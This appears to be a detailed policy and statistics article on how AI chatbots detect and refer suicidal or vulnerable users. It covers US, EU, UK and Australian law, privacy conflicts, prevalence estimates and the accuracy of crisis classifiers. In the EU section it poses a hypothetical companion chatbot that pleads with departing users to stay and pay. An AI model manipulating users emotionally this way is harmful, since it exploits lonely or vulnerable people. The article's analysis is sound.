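An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to undergo regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law still requires evidence-based methods for "measuring suicidal ideation", but the only number companies must report is the referral count. Auditing a sample of conversations, including some the system did not flag, would give a much better idea of what the system misses.

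### Europe's rules against exploitation

European Union law focuses more on how companies treat vulnerable people than on detecting them. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that unfairly distort consumers' decisions. Courts usually consider a practice's effect on an average consumer. They instead consider its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.

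The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats these characteristics as examples and describes vulnerability as dynamic and situational, much like Luna's idea of layers. But the directive concerns commercial decisions. It could apply to a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely user into renewing a subscription, but it is poorly suited to a chatbot that gives a suicidal user a bad answer.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour, commercial or otherwise, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

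A company can comply without knowing which of its users are poor, disabled or 12 years old. Suppose a companion chatbot responds to every goodbye by pleading with the user to stay and pay for another hour. A regulator could use tests or complaints to show that this exploits children, and the company could remove the plea for everyone. To refer suicidal users to a helpline, however, a company has to identify which users are suicidal.

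A recently bereaved adult with no disability and enough money may not fit any of the three grounds in the AI Act's list. A chatbot that fails to recognise a crisis also isn't necessarily exploiting anyone, so the Act's ban on exploitation can't replace a duty to offer help.

The American bans on manipulative techniques cover similar behaviour but protect only minors, so companies may still need to work out who is under 18. States could avoid that problem by extending some of these bans to adults. Few adults would object if a companion chatbot stopped pretending to be upset when they logged off.

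### Congress, Britain and Australia

The main bills on AI companions in the US Congress use age to decide whom to protect. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. In May it was awaiting a full Senate vote, according to the law firm Covington.

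The House passed a different package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would not override state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). It omits a central requirement of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, that platforms design their products with children's safety in mind.

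On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously sent the Kids Online Safety Act to the floor. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. The committee advanced four proposals that day, some of which addressed chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

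Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar companion chatbots from romantic interactions with children.

A broader Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the final wording covered companion chatbot laws and Congress replaced them only with rules for minors, suicidal adults would no longer be covered by the referral requirements that some states now impose.

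Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The act covers chatbots that search the web and chatbots on services where users share content with one another, but it does not cover some one-to-one chatbots. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

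Australia relies on industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner enforces. Since March 2026, these have required AI companion services to protect minors from sexual content and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Riskier services must also check users' ages. Both countries base their strongest protections on age and type of content, and companies can apply them without scoring each user's mental health.

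### Detecting risk creates health data

A system that flags someone as suicidal creates sensitive health information about that person, even if they never mentioned a diagnosis. Hanson writes that such inferences count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's Data Privacy Act, which heavily restrict their use.

Washington's privacy act generally requires consent to collect health data, unless the company needs the data to provide a product or service the consumer requested. The operator of a companion chatbot can reasonably argue that it needs this data, because the state's chatbot law forbids it to offer the product without a detection protocol. That argument works for checking a message and showing a helpline, but it is much weaker for keeping a risk score for months or using flagged conversations to train another classifier.

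Connecticut's privacy act lets companies take immediate steps to protect a person's life or physical safety. That provision fits an emergency better than it fits routine monitoring of everyone's messages.

A company could reduce the conflict by checking each message, discarding the result and keeping only an anonymous count. But Oregon and Connecticut require a stronger response to users who have already received a referral, so the company has to remember who they are. Connecticut sets no time limit, so if someone makes an alarming remark in January and another in November, the second may require the stronger response. The company would therefore have to keep a sensitive record for those ten months.

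Privacy rules also make it harder to improve detection. Under HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, one way to anonymise clinical records is to remove 18 kinds of identifying detail, but Hanson points out that this can also remove context a classifier needs. The alternative is for an expert to judge that the risk of identifying anyone is low. This allows more detail to remain, but a language model may still identify people from distinctive phrases. Where laws let users withdraw consent, the people most at risk may be the most likely to withhold their data.

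### Who should be exempt?

Technology companies want exemptions for some of their key products, according to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. They have a reasonable complaint about broad definitions. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a shop's chatbot could be regulated as a companion if it tries to build brand loyalty. New York's Business Council argued that the second bill would effectively ban minors from essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Exempting simple tools would also avoid requiring a spelling tutor to collect mental-health data that it has no other reason to hold.

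But people in distress also confide in products not sold as companions, as the woman with the cover letter shows. An exemption based on marketing would let a company escape the law by calling a general assistant a productivity tool. Exempting products according to what they can discuss would be better. California does this for video games, exempting only bots that stick to the game and cannot talk about mental health or self-harm.

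Companies have a better case for a privacy exemption, since a state should not punish them for detection it requires. However, a general exemption for "safety" could let companies build lasting mental-health profiles and use these for advertising. A narrower exemption could cover detection and referral, ban other uses of the results, and set a date for deleting them.

*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, proposes a legal defence for companies that adopt specified safety protocols in good faith. This would help careful companies that cannot tell whether their methods count as "reasonable" or "evidence-based". But a company can have a thorough protocol and still use a classifier that misses most suicidal users. The defence should therefore also require the company to publish how often its system catches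 the cases it is meant to detect.

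## How many chatbot users are at risk?

A company can get a better idea of how many users are in danger by estimating how often signs of risk appear in its conversations than by counting referrals. OpenAI published such estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, for the three areas its taxonomies cover.

| Area | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
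| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Sharma and colleagues, so the first figure meant about 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, so if the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people now show these signs each week. When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it called serious safety situations "rare". They are rare as a percentage, but they still involve a large number of people.

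The three user shares add up to 0.37%, but OpenAI warns that some people show more than one kind of risk. It gives no combined figure. The share of users who show at least one kind must lie between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users because people in trouble also ask about other things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as anyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows those signs (0.01% divided by 0.07%). For emotional attachment, it is one in five. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the message count uses a broader definition than the user count.

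OpenAI calls all these numbers its best current estimates and says they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It gives no margins of error.

### Figures from other companies

The nearest equivalent for Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300 in a sample from a single week in December 2025. They rated vulnerability as none, mild, moderate or severe, and reserved "severe" for users whose capacity was badly compromised, such as someone in an acute crisis or facing an imminent threat to their safety. The cause could be a mental-health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval, so this category is broader than suicidal planning.

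One in 300 is about 0.33%, roughly double OpenAI's figure for suicide. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the Claude study counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

The Claude figure also depends on two models. A small one first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger one then rated the rest, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. A model that rated every moderate case as severe would also be within one level. Missing relevant conversations would make the published figure too low and inflated ratings would make it too high, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which error is larger.

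Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a much broader group. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people sought advice on what to do in their own lives, and 27% of those conversations were about health and wellness. Personal guidance on health and wellness therefore made up about 1.6% of the filtered conversations. Many of the people asking were probably not in distress, since the health questions included topics such as medication doses.

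Comparable figures for Gemini and Character.AI are hard to find. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* attributes the lack of public knowledge largely to the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies.

### What population surveys find

Surveys give much higher estimates of risk. SAMHSA's 2025 survey covered more than 60,000 Americans. Most of the following past-year rates come from SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026).

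| In the past year | Adults | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | Not asked | 11.2% |
| Major depressive episode | 7.4% | 15.1% |
| Serious mental illness | 6.9% | Adults only |

Adolescents report suicidal thoughts about twice as often as adults, and attempts about three times as often. But between 2021 and 2025, the share of adolescents with serious thoughts of suicide fell from 12.9% to 10.4%, while the share of adults who attempted suicide rose from 0.7% to 0.9%.

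The adolescent rates are probably too low. SAMHSA let teenagers answer "I'm not sure" or "I don't want to answer", and when asked about suicidal thoughts, 7.2% chose the first and 6.6% the second. If a third of these teenagers had had such thoughts, the rate would be about 15%. If all of them had, which is very unlikely, it would be 24%.

SAMHSA does not survey people in jails, psychiatric hospitals or nursing homes, or homeless people outside shelters. It also sets a fairly high bar by asking whether people seriously thought about trying to kill themselves, so the woman with the cover letter, who wished she were dead, could truthfully answer no.

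Counts of mental illness are even less stable. When SAMHSA recalculated its 2024 figures with its new statistical model, its estimate of adults with serious mental illness rose from 14.6 million to 20.4 million, while its estimate of adults with any mental illness fell from 61.5 million to 56.4 million.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The share of American adults who report serious suicidal thoughts in a year is 35 times OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit suicidal planning or intent in a week. Part of the gap exists because most people who think about suicide never make a plan. The share of adults who made one, 1.8%, is a better comparison, and it is still 12 times OpenAI's figure.

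The rest could come from time and disclosure. A person who made a plan in March counts in a survey covering the whole year, but would show up in ChatGPT's data only in the weeks when they were in crisis, and only if they mentioned it. As a rough approximation:

$$\text{weekly share} \approx \text{yearly share} \times \frac{\text{weeks affected}}{52} \times \text{share who tell the chatbot}$$

If the 1.8% of people who make a plan are affected for 13 weeks of the year, and a third of those affected tell ChatGPT each week, then the share of people telling it in a given week is 1.8% × 0.25 × 0.33, or 0.15%. This matches OpenAI's estimate. But 0.15% also fits people who are affected for just over four weeks and always tell ChatGPT, or people who are affected all year, with one in 12 telling it each week. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's estimate whether nearly everyone tells ChatGPT during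 a short crisis or very few people do during a long one.

This approximation treats ChatGPT's users as a cross-section of American adults who all use it every week. Its users live all over the world and include teenagers, and someone who stops opening the app during a crisis isn't counted in the weekly figure.

Some people also tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they hide from everyone else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided such thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her may well hide them from a survey too. The people who disclose these thoughts to ChatGPT are therefore not simply a subset of those who would report them in SAMHSA's survey.

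### One service, three definitions

The choice of definition makes an enormous difference to the number of people a company must protect. The table below applies clinical, age and behavioural definitions to a service with a billion weekly users, on these assumptions:

- The service has 900 million adult users and 100 million aged 13 to 17, in line with the earlier estimate for ChatGPT. It has no younger users.
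- Users everywhere have the same rates of illness and suicidal thoughts as the Americans in SAMHSA's 2025 survey, and the rates for ages 12 to 17 also hold for ages 13 to 17.
- OpenAI's shares from October 2025 still hold, and apply to adults and teenagers together.
- The clinical and age rows count everyone who meets the definition, whether or not the company could identify them. The behavioural rows count only people who show signs in their conversations.

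| Definition | Who counts | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Adults with any mental illness in the past year | 185 million |
| Clinical | Adults with serious mental illness in the past year | 62 million |
| Clinical | Anyone with serious thoughts of suicide in the past year | 58 million |
| Clinical | Anyone who attempted suicide in the past year | 11 million |
| Age | Everyone under 18 | 100 million |
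| Behavioural | Anyone with at least one of OpenAI's three kinds of sign this week | 1.5 to 3.7 million |
| Behavioural | Anyone with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent this week | 1.5 million |
| Behavioural | Anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania this week | 0.7 million |

The largest number is about 265 times the smallest. Even for suicide alone, the company would get 1.5 million people by counting explicit signs this week and 58 million by counting serious thoughts over the past year.

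The weakest assumption is that American rates apply to users in other countries. Rates of mental illness and suicidal thoughts vary between countries, as does people's willingness to report them, so the clinical rows could easily be off by tens of millions of people. OpenAI's shares describe its users worldwide, so the behavioural rows depend less on American surveys, but they do depend on how well OpenAI's classifiers work.

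The age rule covers more people than most of the clinical rules but still misses most of those at risk. Minors make up about 10 million (18%) of the 58 million users with serious thoughts of suicide, and 2.9 million (26%) of the 11 million who attempted suicide. Of the 100 million minors, 97 million made no attempt. These results are close to the earlier hypothetical in which minors had three times the adult risk.

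The clinical rows are the hardest to act on because a chatbot company doesn't know who had a mental illness last year. Even complete treatment records would leave out many of these people. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that only 50.3% of adults with such thoughts received any mental-health treatment in the past year.

The number a company should use depends on what it is planning. It should start from the weekly count when deciding how many reviewers it needs on a given day. For decisions about how the ordinary chatbot should talk about death, it should consider the 58 million people, because most of them will use the service in many weeks when nothing they type triggers a classifier.

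### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 of the 999,900 who aren't. Counting every flag as a case would overestimate the number of sick people about a hundredfold.

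Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the test makes each kind of mistake. The share of people flagged consists of true cases that the test catches and non-cases that it flags in error:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

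$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the first example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flagged 135 of 1,000 users. The formula's numerator is then 0.135 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.035, and its denominator is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.70. Dividing them gives 5%, which is correct because 50 of the 1,000 users were at risk.

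When a condition is rare, a small error in the estimate of specificity can greatly change the corrected prevalence. Suppose a classifier flags 1.1% of users and has a sensitivity of 90%. The true prevalence is about 0.11% if its specificity is 99%, but about 0.67% if its specificity is 99.5%. On a service with a billion users, that half-point difference raises the estimated number of people at risk from 1.1 million to 6.7 million.

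At a specificity of 98.9%, the estimate falls to zero because false positives alone would account for every flag. At lower specificities it is negative, which means at least one input is wrong. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. With specificity at 99.5%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the estimate only from 0.67% to 0.86%.

OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity behind its figures, or say whether it corrected the figures for classification errors. If 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged, specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise there would be more false positives than flagged users. If sensitivity is 80%, the true share is about 0.06% with a specificity of 99.9% and about 0.18% with a specificity of 99.99%. On a service with a billion users, those shares correspond to about 630,000 and 1.75 million people, even though both specificities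 are nearly perfect.

Specificity is hard to measure that precisely. A classifier that is 99.9% specific wrongly flags ten of every 10,000 people who are not at risk, and one that is 99.99% specific wrongly flags one. To tell the two apart reliably, reviewers would have to check many thousands of people who are not at risk, and do so more accurately than the classifiers. A reviewer who misjudges one in 1,000 of these people makes as many mistakes as the 99.9% specific classifier.

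Reading a random sample of conversations instead of using a classifier doesn't solve the problem. Among 10,000 randomly chosen users, a company would expect to find 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning, give or take about eight from chance alone. Its staff would also have to read the private conversations of 9,985 people who showed no such signs. On a chatbot built for therapy, such as Ash, the share of users with these signs is likely to be much higher, so both methods should work better.

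OpenAI's estimate still gives a rough idea of how many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans, probably around a million a week. A later change from, say, 0.15% to 0.12% would be weak evidence that the users had changed, because a small adjustment to the classifier could also produce it.

### Who turns to chatbots for emotional support?

Many more people discuss their feelings with chatbots than show signs of a crisis. In November 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21. According to AJMC, a health-care publication, 1,009 of the 1,727 people invited completed the survey. RAND weighted the answers to represent more than 42.8 million young people.

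EMARKETER's *1 in 5 youths now use AI for mental health support* reports that 19% of the young people surveyed had used AI for mental-health support, up from 13% a year earlier. That share represents about 8 million people. The rate was higher among young women (25%) and those aged 18 to 21 (24%).

Few of the young people who used AI for support did so often, with 43% using it monthly, 11% weekly and 6% daily or almost daily. This last group therefore made up about 1% of all young people, but that estimate is based on roughly a dozen respondents and could be badly wrong.

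Broader questions produce much higher numbers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which includes emotional support and conversations about mental health. Companionship can also mean chatting for fun, so RAND's 19% is a better guide to how many teenagers rely on a chatbot when they are unhappy.

Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental-health purposes, according to Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*.

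### Are people with mental illness over-represented?

Stanford SPIRALS describes a widely quoted figure of 49% as the share of people with self-reported mental-health issues who use chatbots for support. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* describes a narrower group, people who report a mental-health condition and already use language models. That group leaves out everyone with a condition who never uses a chatbot, so comparing the 49% with the 24% for all adults doesn't show that people with mental illness turn to chatbots far more than others do.

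The difference could be large enough to erase the apparent gap. Tech Policy Press cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly. If people with a mental-health condition were equally likely to use them, 49% of those users would be only about 25% of everyone with a condition, almost the same as the rate for all adults. The surveys asked different people at different times, so this calculation doesn't rule out a gap, but it does show that the 49% figure is weak evidence for one.

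RAND's survey offers a fairer comparison. EMARKETER reports that 28% of young people who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months had used AI for support, compared with 19% overall. People with mental-health concerns seem to be over-represented among those who seek such help from chatbots.

These surveys don't show whether people with mental illness are over-represented among heavy users in general. Someone who asks a chatbot for emotional support may use it only once a month, and a heavy user may be a programmer who never mentions a feeling. Software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled. Researchers would need to measure both total use and mental health in the same people. They would also have to follow those people over time to learn whether illness led to heavy use or the reverse.

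The table of a billion users assumes that chatbot users are as healthy as everyone else. If serious mental illness were one and a half times as common among adult users as in the general population, the number of adult users who have it would rise from 62 million to 93 million.

People without access to other care may be over-represented too. Anthropic found users who told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. SAMHSA found that among American adults with serious thoughts of suicide, 54% of the insured had received mental-health treatment, compared with 26% of the uninsured. A chatbot that treated users as vulnerable only if they had a diagnosis or a therapist would overlook many people who lack other care.

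## How accurately do classifiers detect suicidal users?

On a service the size of ChatGPT, even an accurate classifier produces millions of false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is the share at risk of suicide. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that assessed each user once a week would wrongly flag about 10 million people every week.

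| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350,000 | 9,985,000 | 11,335,000 |
| Not flagged | 150,000 | 988,515,000 | 988,665,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 998,500,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier correctly flags 1.35 million at-risk users and misses 150,000. It also wrongly flags about 10 million others, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are at risk, is about 12%.

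Raising the classifier's sensitivity to 99% would barely change that proportion, bringing positive predictive value to 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would reduce the number of wrongly flagged users to about one million and bring positive predictive value to 57%.

Many classifiers score messages instead of people, which makes the requirement stricter. Suppose someone who is not at risk sends 50 messages a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag that week is about 5%. Keeping it at 1% would require a specificity of about 99.98% per message. In practice the errors probably cluster, since a crime novelist may set off the classifier every day and someone who only asks about tax never will. Fewer people would then get false flags, but some would get them repeatedly.

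Testers would need to run about 15,000 harmless messages with no false flags to confirm a specificity of 99.98%, but recent tests have used about 1,100 or fewer.

### The Ash audit

The best evidence from real users comes from the therapy chatbot Ash, which has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. Its maker trained the conversational model to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages. In the classifier, a fast model flags messages that might be relevant and a slower language model checks them. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

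In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company. They drew the sessions at random, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Another AI model, called the judge, checked each session four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

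| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in which the judge had to see risk | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Flagged by the classifier too | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 |
| Real risk, according to the psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Real risk, and the chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 sessions with real risk, and in 77 of them the chatbot gave crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, it calmed the user without offering any resources, and the user said in feedback afterwards that the urge had gone away.

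The chatbot missed only three of the 80 sessions that got past the classifier, which is good evidence for having two safeguards. The numbers don't include any sessions that the classifier, the chatbot and the judge all missed.

Stamatis and colleagues don't report the classifier's sensitivity, but their numbers imply it was at most 85%. Among the sessions the judge flagged, the classifier also flagged 456 and missed 80 real cases. The 85% figure assumes all 456 were real, but nobody reviewed them. If only half were real, sensitivity was 74%.

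The study's reported failure rate is 0.38%, or three failures among 800 flagged sessions. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions, so no failure was possible in them. Among the other 536, the rate rises to 0.56%, which is still low.

### What six cases can show

The psychologists saw only the sessions the judge selected, so the audit also had to check the judge's accuracy. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six sessions. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five sessions that contained no suicidal ideation or self-injury.

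Detecting six out of six cases is a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that detects 80% of cases on average would still detect all six about a quarter of the time, and one that detects 54% would do so about once in 40 tries.

A similar problem affects the study's upper limit on failures. Zero failures in 600 sessions means that the true rate is probably below 0.5% of all sessions. But only 1% of the sessions contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of the people at risk got no crisis resources.

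The clinicians would have needed about 30 cases, with none missed by the classifier, to be 95% confident that its sensitivity exceeds 90%. Finding that many at Ash's rate would mean reading about 3,000 sessions. On a general chatbot where 0.15% of users are at risk, it would mean reviewing about 20,000 users.

The sample gives a better estimate of false alarms, because it contained 594 sessions without risk. The judge left 589 of them unflagged, a specificity of 99.2%. Its positive predictive value of 55% is much higher than the 12% in the billion-user example, mainly because risk was nearly seven times as common in the sample. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be correct. That share could be anywhere from 7% to 33%, because the confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%.

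### MindGuard

Sword Health, a digital health company, built MindGuard, a pair of small classifiers, to distinguish ordinary talk about mental health from an emergency. The classifiers assign each user message one of three labels, based on the message and the conversation before it (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, *MindGuard*, 2026).

- **Safe.** The message shows no imminent risk. It may still describe depression, anxiety, past trauma or a feeling of drowning in work.
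- **Self-harm.** The message suggests an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, whether the user says so directly or indirectly.
- **Harm to others.** The message suggests an imminent risk to an identifiable person, including abuse or neglect of a dependant.

Farinhas and most of his colleagues work for Sword Health. For their test, ten licensed psychologists played low-risk and high-risk versions of seven types of patient in text conversations with an AI therapist, each lasting about 25 minutes. Three other psychologists then labelled the messages by majority vote. The test set has 67 conversations and 1,134 user messages, of which about 42 (3.7%) are unsafe, split almost evenly between self-harm and harm to others.

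The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but nearly every message was safe, so people labeling at random in the right proportions would also have agreed most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and for the psychologists it was 0.57. They disagreed about roughly 64 messages, more than the 42 that ended up with an unsafe label.

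Farinhas and colleagues compared MindGuard with general-purpose filters from Meta (Llama Guard 3) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). They set each classifier's threshold so that it caught 90% or 95% of the unsafe messages, then counted how many safe messages it wrongly flagged. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Classifier | Safe messages flagged at 90% sensitivity | Safe messages flagged at 95% sensitivity |
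|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 93.1% |

At 90% sensitivity, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged about 34 messages and the better Llama Guard model about 72. MindGuard's advantage is real, but its developer, Sword Health, also wrote the definitions that all the classifiers had to apply. Small differences mean little, since raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% means catching about two more messages.

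A false-positive rate of 3.1% is also high for a chatbot that many people use every day. The test conversations averaged 17 user messages. If errors were independent, about 41% of entirely safe conversations of that length would contain at least one false flag. A therapy app might accept that if a flag only made the chatbot more careful, but it could not send every flag to a human reviewer.

MindGuard's definition of risk may also exclude people like the woman with the cover letter, who wished she were dead. Its training data labels passive ideation as safe if the person has strong protective factors, meaning things that make them less likely to act on such thoughts. A clinician may find that sensible, but California requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation, with no exception for protective factors. A classifier could therefore match MindGuard's labels perfectly and still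 miss people whom the law probably covers.

### Verily's filter

The health technology company Verily reports much better results for its own filter. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested it on 1,800 short messages written by language models. Half described a crisis, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder, and two clinicians checked the labels. The filter flagged 99.0% of the crisis messages (sensitivity) and correctly left 99.2% of the others unflagged (specificity). Eight of the paper's nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it.

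The test was fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis half of the set dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. A filter that flagged every unhappy message would do well, because few people sound desperate when they ask about these matters.

Nelson and colleagues then tested the filter on 794 mental-health messages from an NVIDIA dataset. Sensitivity stayed high at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The filter wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless messages, up from 0.8%, probably because the harmless messages in this dataset were closer in subject to the dangerous ones.

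They also tested a filter that OpenAI offers to developers, which may differ from the classifiers inside ChatGPT. The last column of the table below shows how often a flag would be correct if 0.15% of the items were true cases. The Ash judge read whole sessions and the other classifiers read messages, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Classifier and test | True cases in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 0.15% |
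|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's AI judge, real sessions | 6 | 100% | 99.2% | 15% |
| MindGuard 8B, psychologists playing patients | About 42 | 90% | 96.9% | 4% |
| Verily's filter, Verily's messages | 900 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | 397 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1% |
| OpenAI's filter, Verily's messages | 900 | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI's filter, NVIDIA's messages | 397 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1% |

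OpenAI's filter has the highest figure in the last column, 39%, because it wrongly flagged only one of Verily's 900 harmless messages. Two more false alarms would have lowered that figure to about 16%. The filter missed more than half of the crisis messages, but the comparison is partly unfair because OpenAI did not design it to detect neglect or psychosis. It caught 67.5% of the messages about suicide.

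The choice of test messages changed the results more than the choice of filter did. Verily's filter had a specificity of 99.2% on one set of messages but a much lower specificity on another. Nelson and colleagues accept that even the best filters will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and they want people to check the flagged messages.

### Why indirect statements get missed

Hanson calls the weakness in detecting passive and ambiguous ideation the "critical gap", a phrase she links to recent pilot studies. Her article gives no error rates for it, but other tests from 2026 also suggest this weakness.

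*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models handled explicit risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). They did even worse on eating disorders, where a user may present the illness as discipline or fitness.

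In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published the largest of these tests, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 versions of chatbot models. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still had trouble when users expressed distress through another request, such as one for a story or role-play about suicide. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models often miss the distress and help with the task (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026).

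These three tests scored chatbots, not the separate classifiers that trigger banners and alerts, so they are only indirect evidence about those classifiers. But detection is difficult for both for the same reasons.

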